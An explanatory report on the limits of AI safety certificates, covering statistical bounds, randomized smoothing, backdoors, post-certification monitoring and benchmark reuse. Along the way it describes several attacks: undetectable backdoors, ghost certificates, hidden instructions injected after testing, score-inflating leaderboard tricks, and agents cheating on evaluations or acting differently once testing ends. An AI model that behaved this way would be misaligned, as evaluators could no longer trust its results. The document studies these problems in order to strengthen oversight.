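The words "similar inputs" in the top row are an important limit. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By Kaur's measures, prompts within a collection were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The collections are meant to imitate attackers, not ordinary users, so this difference doesn't make them bad tests. But finding no weakness with them, however many prompts are used, supports a claim about daily use only if somebody can show that the two kinds of input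 are related.

### How people read a certificate

Buyers may not learn the limits of a test result, even when the testers stated them carefully. Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, has had this problem for years. An approved laboratory tests a product, such as a router, against a written list of security claims, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. More than 30 countries recognise the certificates, and the United States requires them for many products used in national security systems.

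Patel, who used to carry out these evaluations, explains that a certificate covers only one version of the product, in one configuration, tested against the listed claims. It doesn't cover features the vendor left off the list, even the ones customers use most, and it doesn't mean the product has no weaknesses.

Buyers are most likely to misread the vulnerability analysis. Patel expects them to picture skilled attackers spending weeks trying to break the product. In evaluations of the kind used in the United States, the laboratory searches public sources for known weaknesses that might apply, then tests whether they do. The laboratory assumes an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. If the product contains an outdated software library that the vendor didn't disclose, the laboratory won't know to look it up.

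A search for weaknesses can miss one that exists. Researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device, a terminal for card payments, by cutting a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Patel says the laboratory missed this attack because nobody there had thought of anything so cheap.

A deeper search can also miss weaknesses. Researchers found a flaw called ROCA in chips that had been certified at high assurance levels and evaluated as resistant to highly capable attackers. The flaw let attackers work out secret encryption keys.

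Testing is also uneven within a single product. A laboratory can easily test how a router responds to incoming connections, because the tester controls the other machine. Connections that the router starts are harder to test, and evaluators may cover them less thoroughly. The certificate records a pass for both, and the scheme doesn't publish the laboratory's detailed report, which would show the difference. Patel also notes that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory little commercial reason to test more thoroughly than required.

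Patel's account draws on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and vulnerability analysis is the part furthest from that experience. The account identifies ways in which evaluations go wrong but doesn't measure how often. However, the PIN-entry and ROCA cases are on the public record, and they show that a certified product can have a serious weakness.

AI products could make the misreading worse. Common Criteria works best when a claim is a list, such as the encryption methods a router supports, because the tester can check each item. Nobody can list all the emails an assistant should resist. If the company put "certified against prompt injection" on its website, customers might reasonably think that covers every trick, even though the evaluator had tried only 300 emails from 30 templates.

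Patel suggests that certificates could give more than a yes or no, such as how far the search for weaknesses went and where testing was thin. For the email assistant, that would mean printing the failure bound, the number of separate tricks, and the attackers' time and access next to the verdict. Patel leaves open whether buyers would read these details.

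## Can a certificate cover untried attacks and later behaviour?

A failure bound from 300 emails applies only to similar emails on the day of the test. Criminals will write emails unlike any of the 300, and customers will use the assistant for months. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover untried inputs, because it holds for every input in a defined region, but later behaviour needs other measures.

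A proof can cover inputs that nobody tries. Suppose a spam filter adds up points for suspicious words, with no word worth more than 5 points, and blocks any email that scores over 100. If a sender disguises any five words in an email with 130 points, it will still score at least 105, so we know the filter will block it without testing the millions of ways to disguise those words.

Neural networks are more complicated than a sum of points. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods of proof worked at the time only for networks with up to about 100,000 internal values. The paper proves a stronger guarantee for randomized smoothing, a method other researchers had recently proposed, which works for networks of any size.

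### Randomized smoothing

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and an attacker can alter the pixels slightly. Randomized smoothing builds a more stable classifier out of the network in four steps:

1. **Add noise:** make many copies of the picture and shift every pixel in each copy by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. **Take the majority answer:** run the network on all the copies and report the answer it gives most often.
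3. **Bound its probability:** use the vote count to work out a lower limit, *p*, on the chance that the network gives this answer for a fresh noisy copy.
4. **Compute the radius:** if *p* is above one half, the majority answer stays the same for every picture within a distance *R* of the original, where

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.16. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A distance of 1 can turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 3% each.

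The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. In the worst case, all the copies the network gets wrong lie in the direction the attacker moves the picture. If the attacker moves it by a distance *d*, the majority's share of the vote can fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), but no lower. In the example, it falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1, and to 50% at 1.16. This limit holds for any network, so the tester doesn't need to look inside it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote alone.

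The certificate can still be wrong, because *p* is estimated from a sample. By the zero-failure bound, 299 unanimous votes support *p* ≥ 0.99 with 95% confidence. Even 100,000 unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 2.

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

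| Radius | Images classified correctly and certified to this radius | Images classified correctly with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Attacks outside the region

The certificate covers every change within the radius, including changes made by attacks not yet invented, but none beyond it. A radius of 1.16 covers turning one black pixel white but not two, because changing two gives a distance of 1.41. A person would hardly notice a picture being rotated by a few degrees, but the rotation changes so many pixels that the result usually falls far outside the radius. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) lists rotation and shifting among the attacks that such certificates are unlikely to cover, along with backdoors and model theft.

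A certificate of this kind also doesn't cover attacks made through language, since they aren't limited to small changes. Nate's note, for example, isn't a slightly altered version of a harmless email that the evaluator could have certified.

### Misleading certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that people misunderstand these certificates even for pictures. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for nearby pictures, but that answer may be wrong. In their example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label, with 75% of the vote, would be useless but would still get a certificate for every picture. An attacker may also have altered the picture before it reached the classifier, and the certificate would then apply to the answer the attacker caused.

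In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues show how to get a wrong label certified. Their program alters the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier, searching for a version whose noisy copies nearly all get the wrong label. In one example, a picture of a dog was certified as a red fox after little visible change. The false label's certified radius was often at least as large as the true label's had been.

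Vo and colleagues point out that this doesn't invalidate the mathematics. If the original dog picture had a certified radius of 1, the attacker must have moved it by more than 1. But whoever receives the altered picture has no original to compare it with, and a change of that size can be invisible to people. Vo and colleagues advise caution in treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

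Publishing the radius can also help attackers, because they can skip changes that are certified to fail. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this information and found the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks.

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other defences, and call the likely result "security theater". They object mainly to how people present certificates, and clearer wording could meet much of that objection. A correct proof also holds against any new attack within its radius, whereas Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 ordinary defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive attacks. Such certificates are worth keeping where something actually limits the attacker to small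 changes, as long as they state that limit and the accuracy next to the radius.

### Certificates for language models and agents

Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for words, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes randomly removing parts of the text. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the replies.

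SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small open models and found that the success rate fell gradually and didn't reach zero. They replaced the assumption with a curve fitted to the results. For strings of gibberish that a search program had tuned to break Llama 2, the success rate after *k* changes was roughly

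0.292e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

An organisation that can accept 5% therefore needs *k* = 6. By their calculation, ten copies of each prompt are typically enough to certify that the defence works 95% of the time.

This is more realistic, but the certificate no longer covers untried attacks, because its key assumption comes from attacks that the researchers ran. The certificate also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random changes. An attacker could adapt by replacing fragile gibberish with a persuasive message like Nate's, which would probably survive six typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the curve may not hold for other attacks and models.

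A certificate can also cover performance on a declared distribution of inputs instead of a region. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, did this for agents that choose tools from a public catalogue. In each trial, a language model added five misleading tools to the catalogue in each of ten rounds, adapting them to the agent's last choice. Some had labels such as "official" but did nothing. The agent passed if it chose a suitable tool every time. In the two hardest tests, each with 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate was about 20%. This is good evidence of a weakness in the small open models they tested, but like the bound for the 300 emails, it comes from sampling and doesn't cover tools unlike those the language model generates.

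Statistical bounds also become harder to apply as an agent's task gets longer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step depends on earlier ones, so the steps aren't the independent trials that standard formulas need. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) avoids assuming independence by calculating the worst case consistent with the measured failure rates of an agent's components, such as a detector for personal data. But for some components it assumes that attackers can't influence the inputs, which may not hold when those inputs include emails, since anyone can send one.

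The most promising approach for hostile text assumes a limit on how many sources the attacker controls, but no limit on what the attacker can write in them. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to actions such as paying an invoice. The system reads each source separately and compares the values it finds. Suppose the attacker controls one source. If two independent sources must agree before the agent pays, the attacker can block a payment but can't cause a wrong one. With three sources, the agent can still pay the right amount by using the value that two of them agree on. In general, getting the right answer despite *k* corrupted sources takes more than 2*k* independent sources in total. Two records count as one source if one is a copy of the other, or if an attacker can forge both by breaking into one company.

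The proof depends on four assumptions: attackers can't forge a source's identity, the list of approved accounts is sound, the system matches each document to the right transaction, and it reads honest documents correctly. The last assumption is a concern because the same model reads every document and could misread them all in the same way.

Independent sources are also scarce. Pandey and colleagues checked 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and found that about 15% appeared to have three or more independent authorities behind the listing, while about three quarters had one. None of 450 software packages had three independent records of where the code came from. The email assistant could use this method before paying a bill, but not when summarising a single email, which has only one source.

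### Backdoors that queries cannot find

The attacker may also be the model's supplier rather than an outsider. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm builds in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key control the classifier's answer. The firm could then charge applicants to learn which last digits of the loan amount will guarantee approval.

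The firm can hide the backdoor with a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but a program can check. The altered classifier treats certain small details of the application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it gives the original classifier's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two classifiers differ.

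Any practical query test will therefore give the same result for the honest and altered classifiers, whether the bank sends 300 applications or 300 million. Yet a tiny change to any application can reverse the altered classifier's decision. The zero-failure bound is still correct, since ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, but it doesn't cover applications changed by someone with the key. Queries alone can't certify that an untrusted supplier's classifier is robust to small changes.

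This conclusion depends on three assumptions:

- The supplier is willing and able to plant the backdoor.
- Nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.
- The tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Somebody who can read the code might notice the signature check.

For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The firm tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The result depends on further assumptions about how hard certain mathematical problems are, and the paper doesn't extend it to large language models.

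Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it builds a new classifier, whose guarantee holds even if the original has a backdoor. But the bank has to add the noise itself, and a firm that knows the noise level can design a backdoor triggered by changes larger than the certified radius. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users can also sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern.

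An outsider who can only plant mislabelled examples in the training data has less power than a dishonest supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted this way can't be protected by a signature. If the model could learn the secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with full access to the model and the same number of examples can learn it too. The defender still has to get those examples, and the proof doesn't cover a supplier who edits the weights directly.

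### Failures that begin after certification

A backdoor needs a secret input, but an attacker can also wait until the certificate is issued before starting the attack. Suppose the email assistant looks up contacts through an outside service run by someone dishonest. The service works normally during the evaluation, then adds hidden instructions to its replies once the company has its certificate. The assistant's version hasn't changed, so its hash still matches.

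Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much damage this can do. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Before the certificate, everything the evaluator can observe looks just as it would without an attacker.
- The attacker can tell when the evaluator issues the certificate.
- The evaluator can't withdraw it and doesn't inspect later uses.
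- The attacker keeps their access.

Let *p* be the normal failure rate, *v* the higher rate once the attacker is active, *H* the number of later uses, and *g* the chance that the evaluator refuses a normal system. The expected number of extra failures can then reach at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *g*).

The evaluator sees what a normal system would show, so the assistant gets its certificate with probability 1 − *g*. Each of the *H* later uses then adds *v* − *p* expected failures.

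Suppose the assistant normally fails in 1% of uses, the dishonest service raises this to 30%, and the evaluator refuses 5% of normal systems. Over 1,000 uses, the expected number of extra failures is 1,000 × 0.29 × 0.95, or about 276, beyond the ten or so that would have happened anyway. This is what an attacker could achieve, not a forecast. The same reasoning applies if the model itself changes its behaviour after testing, which would require it to be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

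The number of test trials doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer or cleverer test doesn't lower the figure, and an attacker who waits until the test is over could still cause as many extra failures. More testing can only support a more precise claim about behaviour during the test, and even that can take many trials. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the event of interest occurs 45% of the time without an attack. Ruling out a rate just one percentage point higher would take about 22,942 trials on average, against a budget of 40. That assumes the evaluator passes 95% of normal systems and wrongly passes a system at the higher rate at most 0.6% of the time. By the same calculation, ruling out a rate ten points higher would still take about 230 trials.

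An evaluator would do better to change the conditions under which the certificate applies than to refuse every system, which would bring the excess to zero but leave nobody with a certificate.

### Expiry and revocation

A certificate for the email assistant should name the version, including the outside services it relies on, and should lapse if any of them changes. It should also state which tasks it covers. For example, it might cover summarising emails and replying to existing contacts, but not deleting files or making payments. If the company enforces those limits, a hijacked assistant can do less harm.

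The certificate also needs an expiry date or a maximum number of uses, which limits *H*. With a limit of 100 uses, the expected excess in the example falls to about 28 failures. But if the company can renew the certificate by passing another announced test, the attacker can behave well during that test and start again afterwards. Over ten such periods, the expected excess would again reach 276 failures. Expiry therefore has to be combined with observation during use and the power to revoke the certificate.

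Singh notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already calls for monitoring after release, including plans for taking a system out of service, and that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market.

### What monitoring guarantees

Singh also proposes a specific monitoring rule. The evaluator registers a reference failure rate, *p*₀, at least as high as the normal rate. After *t* uses with *K* failures, they compute

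(*r*/*p*₀)^*K* × ((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*₀))^(*t* − *K*)

for *H* evenly spaced failure rates *r* between *p*₀ and 1, and average the results. Each term gives how many times more likely the record would be at rate *r* than at *p*₀. If the average ever reaches 1/α, the evaluator shuts the system down for good. With α = 0.05, that happens at 20.

The rule comes with two guarantees. If the true failure rate stays at or below *p*₀, the chance of a false alarm over all *H* uses is at most α. And whatever the attacker does, even if they can see the running score, the number of failures beyond the reference rate (for *H* of at least 8) can't exceed

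√(½*H*(ln(*H*/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − *p*₀)/(4*p*₀).

For the email assistant, with *p*₀ at 1% and α at 5%, this ceiling is about 133 failures over 1,000 uses and 431 over 10,000. Without monitoring, the expected excess would be 276 and 2,755. A tenfold increase in uses therefore raises the excess tenfold without monitoring, but only roughly triples the ceiling with it. An attacker who switched to a 30% failure rate would usually set off the alarm after two or three failures. The ceiling allows for a patient attacker who keeps the rate just low enough to stay below the threshold.

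Averaging over many failure rates is important because a monitor that tests for a single rate can miss an attacker who chooses a lower one, and the excess failures then keep growing with use. In one of Singh's calculations, with 100 uses and a reference rate of 22.5%, the worst case was about 35 extra failures for a single-rate monitor and 14 for the averaged one.

Both guarantees assume that the evaluator correctly records whether each use was a failure. The evaluator knew which emails contained hidden instructions in the original test, but nobody knows this in daily use, and a successful attack may leave no visible sign. The evaluator could slip emails with known answers into live inboxes, but an attacker who can recognise them will not attack them.

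The evaluator can also set the reference rate too high or too low. If the normal failure rate is 1% and the evaluator sets the reference at 2% to be safe, an attacker can cause an extra 100 failures over 10,000 uses without exceeding it. If the reference is too low, a harmless change in customers' mail could push the assistant over the limit and shut it down for everyone. The company would lose money from every shutdown, so someone else should have the power to order one.

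The rule also counts all failures equally and takes effect only after they happen. It can limit how many unwanted replies the assistant sends, but if the assistant's first failure is forwarding a customer's medical records to a stranger, revoking the certificate won't get them back. For actions like that, the company needs a safeguard before the action, such as asking the customer to confirm.

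## What may be revealed, and when must a challenge be retired?

If every new version of the email assistant needs a new certificate, the evaluator could save a lot of work by reusing the same 300 emails. Whether that is sound depends on what the company learned from earlier tests. The company can learn a lot without seeing the emails, because each score reveals a little about the right answers.

### How scores leak

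Suppose the company also sells a filter that labels emails as safe or hostile. The evaluator keeps 1,000 emails sealed, accepts lists of 1,000 labels, and tells the company what percentage of each list is right. An engineer who has never read the emails can still get a good score:

1. **Guess:** submit *k* lists of random labels. Nearly all of them score between 45% and 55%.
2. **Invert:** if a list scored below 50%, swap all its labels, so that 48% becomes 52%.
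3. **Vote:** give each email the label that most of the lists now give it.

After the swaps, the average list is right on about 51.3% of the emails. That edge is tiny, but it adds up when many lists vote. With *n* emails, the final list should score about

Φ(0.8√(*k*/*n*)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. That is 60% after 100 lists and 69% after 400. The engineer still knows nothing about hostile emails, so a filter that chose its labels this way would be right on only 50% of new ones.

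Scores are much more reliable if the company chooses all its filters before it sees any results. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of *k* filters then scores within

√(ln(2*k*/δ)/(2*n*))

of its true accuracy. The number of filters hardly matters, because it is inside a logarithm. The table compares the two cases for 1,000 emails and δ = 5%.

| Scores seen | Error bound if the filters are chosen in advance | Inflation from the voting trick |
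|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 29 points |

Even with a million filters chosen in advance, the bound is only 9.4 points. Blum and Hardt (2015) note in *The Ladder* that an ordinary leaderboard's error can instead grow with the square root of the number of entries.

Few engineers would submit random labels, but an honest one might produce a similar effect by trying 100 settings and combining those that raised the score. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who makes this kind of mistake while following a common procedure. The analyst has 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 features, none of them related to the labels. The analyst looks for features that correlate with the label in both sets and combines 500 of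 them into a classifier. It scores over 63% on the held-out set, though no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The score is inflated because the analyst used the held-out set both to choose the features and to test the classifier.

Kaggle usually limits how often teams can submit, rounds the scores, and ranks the final entries on a separate part of the test for which no scores have been released. The separate part protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still drift upwards during the contest. Researchers have proposed several ways to reveal less.

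### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues put a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst can do anything with the training data but gets held-out results only through the program. For the email filter, it would work like this:

1. The company submits a filter, and the program computes its accuracy on the training emails and on the held-out emails.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, the program returns the training accuracy. The company could have worked that out itself, so it learns only that the two figures are close.
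3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with some random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so the company can't work out the held-out accuracy by submitting filters close to the limit. The technique comes from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here it keeps any single held-out email from having much influence on the answers.

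Thresholdout prevented the overfitting on the meaningless data, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about four points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the features slightly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The budget is the main practical limit. In theory, the number of questions the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, but the number of overfitted filters it can handle grows only with roughly the square of that size. A company that submits mostly overfitted filters will soon use up the budget.

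The proof also requires far more data than most evaluators have. Its formula calls for about 1.4 million held-out emails to guarantee that 100 answers are accurate to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use. They used looser settings in their experiment, so the guarantee doesn't cover the good results they got there. The method also assumes that the training and held-out emails come from the same source, so it can't be used to test unfamiliar attacks.

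### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method for contests. It shows each entrant their best score so far, and a new entry changes that score only if it beats the old one by a set margin, such as one percentage point. The program rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin. With a one-point margin, the score can improve only about 100 times however many entries there are, so most entries reveal very little. An engineer trying the voting trick would usually see the same score and wouldn't know which lists to invert.

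Blum and Hardt attacked both the Ladder and Kaggle's usual leaderboard with entries designed to inflate the score. Kaggle's scores quickly became inaccurate as the number of entries grew, while the Ladder's had only a small bias. On real entries from a Kaggle photo contest with little overfitting, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking.

The Ladder gives no estimate for an entry that doesn't improve on the best earlier entry. This works for a contest, but an evaluator who needs the failure rate of every version can't use it. Blum and Hardt accept this limit because other researchers have shown, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient program can accurately score many more than *n*² entries if each may depend on earlier scores.

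The guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 100 entries, the formula allows an error of more than 30 points, so the practical case for the Ladder depends on the experiments. Entrants can also get more feedback by opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so with ten accounts, the same guarantee would require a test ten times as large.

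### The Generic Holdout

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes revealing only whether each system passed. Suppose the company submits one version after another and stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the company could have drawn up the same list of versions in advance by assuming each would fail. The tighter bound for systems chosen in advance therefore applies.

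Suppose a version of the email assistant passes if it resists all 300 emails. A version with a true failure rate of 2% or more has at most a 0.23% chance of passing, because 0.98^300 is about 0.0023. If the company submits 21 such versions, the chance that any of them passes is at most 21 times that, or 4.9%. The evaluator could therefore use the same 300 emails on up to 21 versions and still certify, with 95% confidence, that the first to pass fails less than 2% of the time. With 600 emails and no failures allowed, the limit rises to more than 9,000 versions. Reuse weakens the claim, since a single version that resisted 300 fresh emails could have been certified as failing less than about 1% of the time.

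The company has to stop soon after a pass, because its later versions may depend on which version passed. If it wants to try for a second pass on the same emails, the limit falls from 21 versions to six, since the evaluator has to allow for the first pass coming at any point.

A bare "fail" also doesn't show engineers what to fix, and a bare "pass" doesn't show how well the version did. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping another held-out set to measure the version that passes. They don't claim the mathematics is new, and Dwork and colleagues had already described a similar program that limits the number of failures instead of passes, which would suit an evaluator who expects almost every version to pass.

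All these methods control only what the company learns from its results. If the assistant runs on the company's own servers, the company receives all 300 emails during the first test, so hiding the scores does little good.

### Why some old tests stayed useful

Reuse has damaged the best-known image-recognition tests less than one would expect, given how much scores can leak. As noted earlier, models kept almost the same ranking on newly collected ImageNet photographs. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) describes similar findings for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 generally fell when researchers rebuilt the tests, but the newer models, which did better on the old tests, also did better on the new ones. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest models' scores should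 have fallen most, because their designers had the longest to adapt to the old pictures. The researchers who rebuilt MNIST found no overfitting. Sculley and colleagues add that public scores in Kaggle contests have predicted the ranking on hidden data well, even with thousands of teams.

Mania and colleagues think part of the reason is that models resemble one another. In their comparison of 66 ImageNet models, two models were typically both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures, compared with the 62% expected if they made their mistakes independently. Testing 100 similar models is much less likely to produce a lucky score than testing 100 different ones. By the standard calculation, an evaluator could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 pictures and expect every score to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking the similarity into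 account raises that number about fourfold.

The number of possible answers also affects how much each query reveals. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so learning that a guess is wrong still leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that, for an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers, the number of queries needed to inflate a score by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. The paper's best practical attack, which started from a good model, gained about three points on ImageNet after 5,000 queries. The voting trick gains ten points with two labels and the same ratio of queries to items.

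Developers' habits may also help. Researchers who look only at whether a model beat the previous best are in effect using the Ladder. Feldman and colleagues add that a strong attack on a test with many labels takes some skill, so a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry one out by accident. Mania and colleagues expect several of these explanations to be true together.

Attack tests have less protection. Each test has only two outcomes, since the assistant either follows the hidden instruction or doesn't. A company whose certificate depends on the result has good reason to study every score, and it may not act in good faith. Similarity between versions offers no protection once the engineers have the test emails, because they can add a filter rule for each email and leave the assistant otherwise unchanged.

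Information about the image tests leaked mostly through scores, but a language model may also have been trained on the test questions and answers, which none of these bounds allows for. Sculley and colleagues found that every major language model they tried had learned the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets in detail. The image results are therefore good evidence that modest reuse of scores can be harmless, but not that leaked questions and answers can be.

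### What counts as exposure

A challenge is exposed if the developers or the system may have learned more from it than the certificate's calculations allow for. Publishing the items exposes it, but a description can be enough, as Sculley and colleagues found in a contest on predicting earthquakes. A few teams discovered and used a research paper that described the hidden test data and included a graph.

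Under the rule that Sculley and colleagues recommend, sending prompts to a provider also counts as exposing them. Many providers let customers turn off prompt storage, but the evaluator then has to trust the provider not to change this policy and everyone who handles the test to use the right setting every time. An evaluator who accepts that risk should say so on the certificate. Emails that only one company has received may still be fresh for its rivals, so the evaluator should also record which emails each company has received.

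The more detail an evaluator reveals about past results, the weaker the guarantee that the next system won't pass by luck. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the results so far could have taken *N* different forms, the chance of a lucky pass is at most *N* times what it would be on a fresh test. A bare pass or fail has two forms, so in the example of 300 emails and a 2% failure rate, it raises the limit from 0.23% to 0.47%. The exact number of failures has 301 possible values, which raises the limit to 70%. A list of which emails got through could take 2^300 forms, which puts the limit above 100% and makes it useless. These are worst cases, and an honest company would weaken the test much less, but they explain why an evaluator might withhold even the number of failures.

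A system can also look up the answers during the test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* draws on a review of the centre's records of AI agents at work. Some test instructions lacked a rule against searching the internet for published solutions, and some task files contained traces of the answer. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit a list of approved sites, because human professionals look things up too and a total ban could make the agents seem less capable than they are.

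CAISI also recommends removing traces of the solution, adding scoring checks that the agent doesn't know about, and reviewing the records of each run. It has several AI models flag suspicious runs for people to check. The models did this better when they had the intended solutions, so evaluators must keep those out of training data too. Publishing the records would let outsiders look for cheating but would expose the tasks, so CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset and holding out the rest.

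### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, shows how a widely used challenge can become less useful over time. It consists of 500 real software issues, each with tests that check whether a proposed fix works.

In the six months before OpenAI abandoned the test, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test, OpenAI audited 27.6% of the test's issues, chosen from those that models often failed to solve. OpenAI reports that at least 59.4% of the audited issues had faulty checks that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 issues, or 16% of the whole test, while the best model was failing about 19%. Many of the remaining failures may therefore have been caused by faulty checks.

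OpenAI also objected that models had trained on the problems and their solutions. This makes the faulty checks a bigger problem, because a model that remembers the official solution can pass a check that rejects other correct ones. A very high score could then reflect memory more than skill. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

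These two faults need different remedies, because a faulty check can be corrected but a published solution can't be made secret again. The issues came from public software projects, so models could have learned from them before the test existed. Because no one had agreed on a rule for retiring the test, developers kept reporting scores on it until one of them investigated.

### Sealed rounds: HydroJEV

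In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set such a rule in advance for their own tests. Their software helps water company operators decide whether an alarm was caused by a cyberattack, a physical fault such as a burst pipe, a harmless change such as a rise in demand, or a broken sensor. A fast AI model called Jev makes an initial assessment of six hours of readings.

Before each round, the researchers fixed the question for the model, the program code and the analysis, and recorded hashes of all three. They then generated the test cases with a simulator. A script analysed each set once and did not allow its results to be overwritten. After that, they used the set only for development. For each round, they also listed the data they had already seen when they designed it.

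Two of the designs they tested combined Jev with a set of hand-written rules. In the simple version, the software accepted every verdict of "harmless" or "broken sensor" from Jev and used the rules for everything else. In the cautious version, it accepted such a verdict only if the rules gave the same one, and otherwise passed the case to a slower language model.

Both versions looked good on the sets from earlier rounds, where the simple version scored 0.047 higher than the rules alone and 0.049 higher than Jev alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. On fresh sets, it scored 0.001 lower than the rules and 0.035 lower than Jev, partly because Jev had mistaken 13 of 50 burst pipes for something less serious and the simple version accepted those verdicts. The cautious version's accuracy on the fresh sets stayed within the margin that Mu and colleagues had set in advance, compared with sending every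 case to the slower model, and it sent that model 35% to 38% fewer cases.

Only two sets were fresh, and one contained deliberately confusing events, so chance or difficulty may explain part of the drop. But results on the old sets had not reliably predicted which design would fail. Without a fresh round, Mu and colleagues could reasonably have recommended both designs.

### A retirement rule

The evaluator of the email assistant could publish a similar rule before the first test:

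- **Normal use:** each set of emails supports one certification run, and the company gets the full results afterwards. The set is then retired.
- **Repeated use:** the evaluator may reuse a set only if the company never receives the emails and learns nothing but pass or fail. The evaluator fixes the number of versions in advance and adjusts the claim to match.
- **Early retirement:** a set is retired at once if someone publishes the emails, the company obtains them, or the assistant could have looked up the answers.
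- **No return:** a retired set never counts as fresh again, even if the company says it has deleted its copy.

The evidence supports treating leaked emails more strictly than published scores. The image tests remained useful after years of published scores, whereas a company that has the emails can write a rule for each one. Strict treatment is expensive because most commercial models run on their developers' servers, so testing exposes the emails and each set would last for only one test. Secure hardware that hides the emails from the company could make each set last longer.

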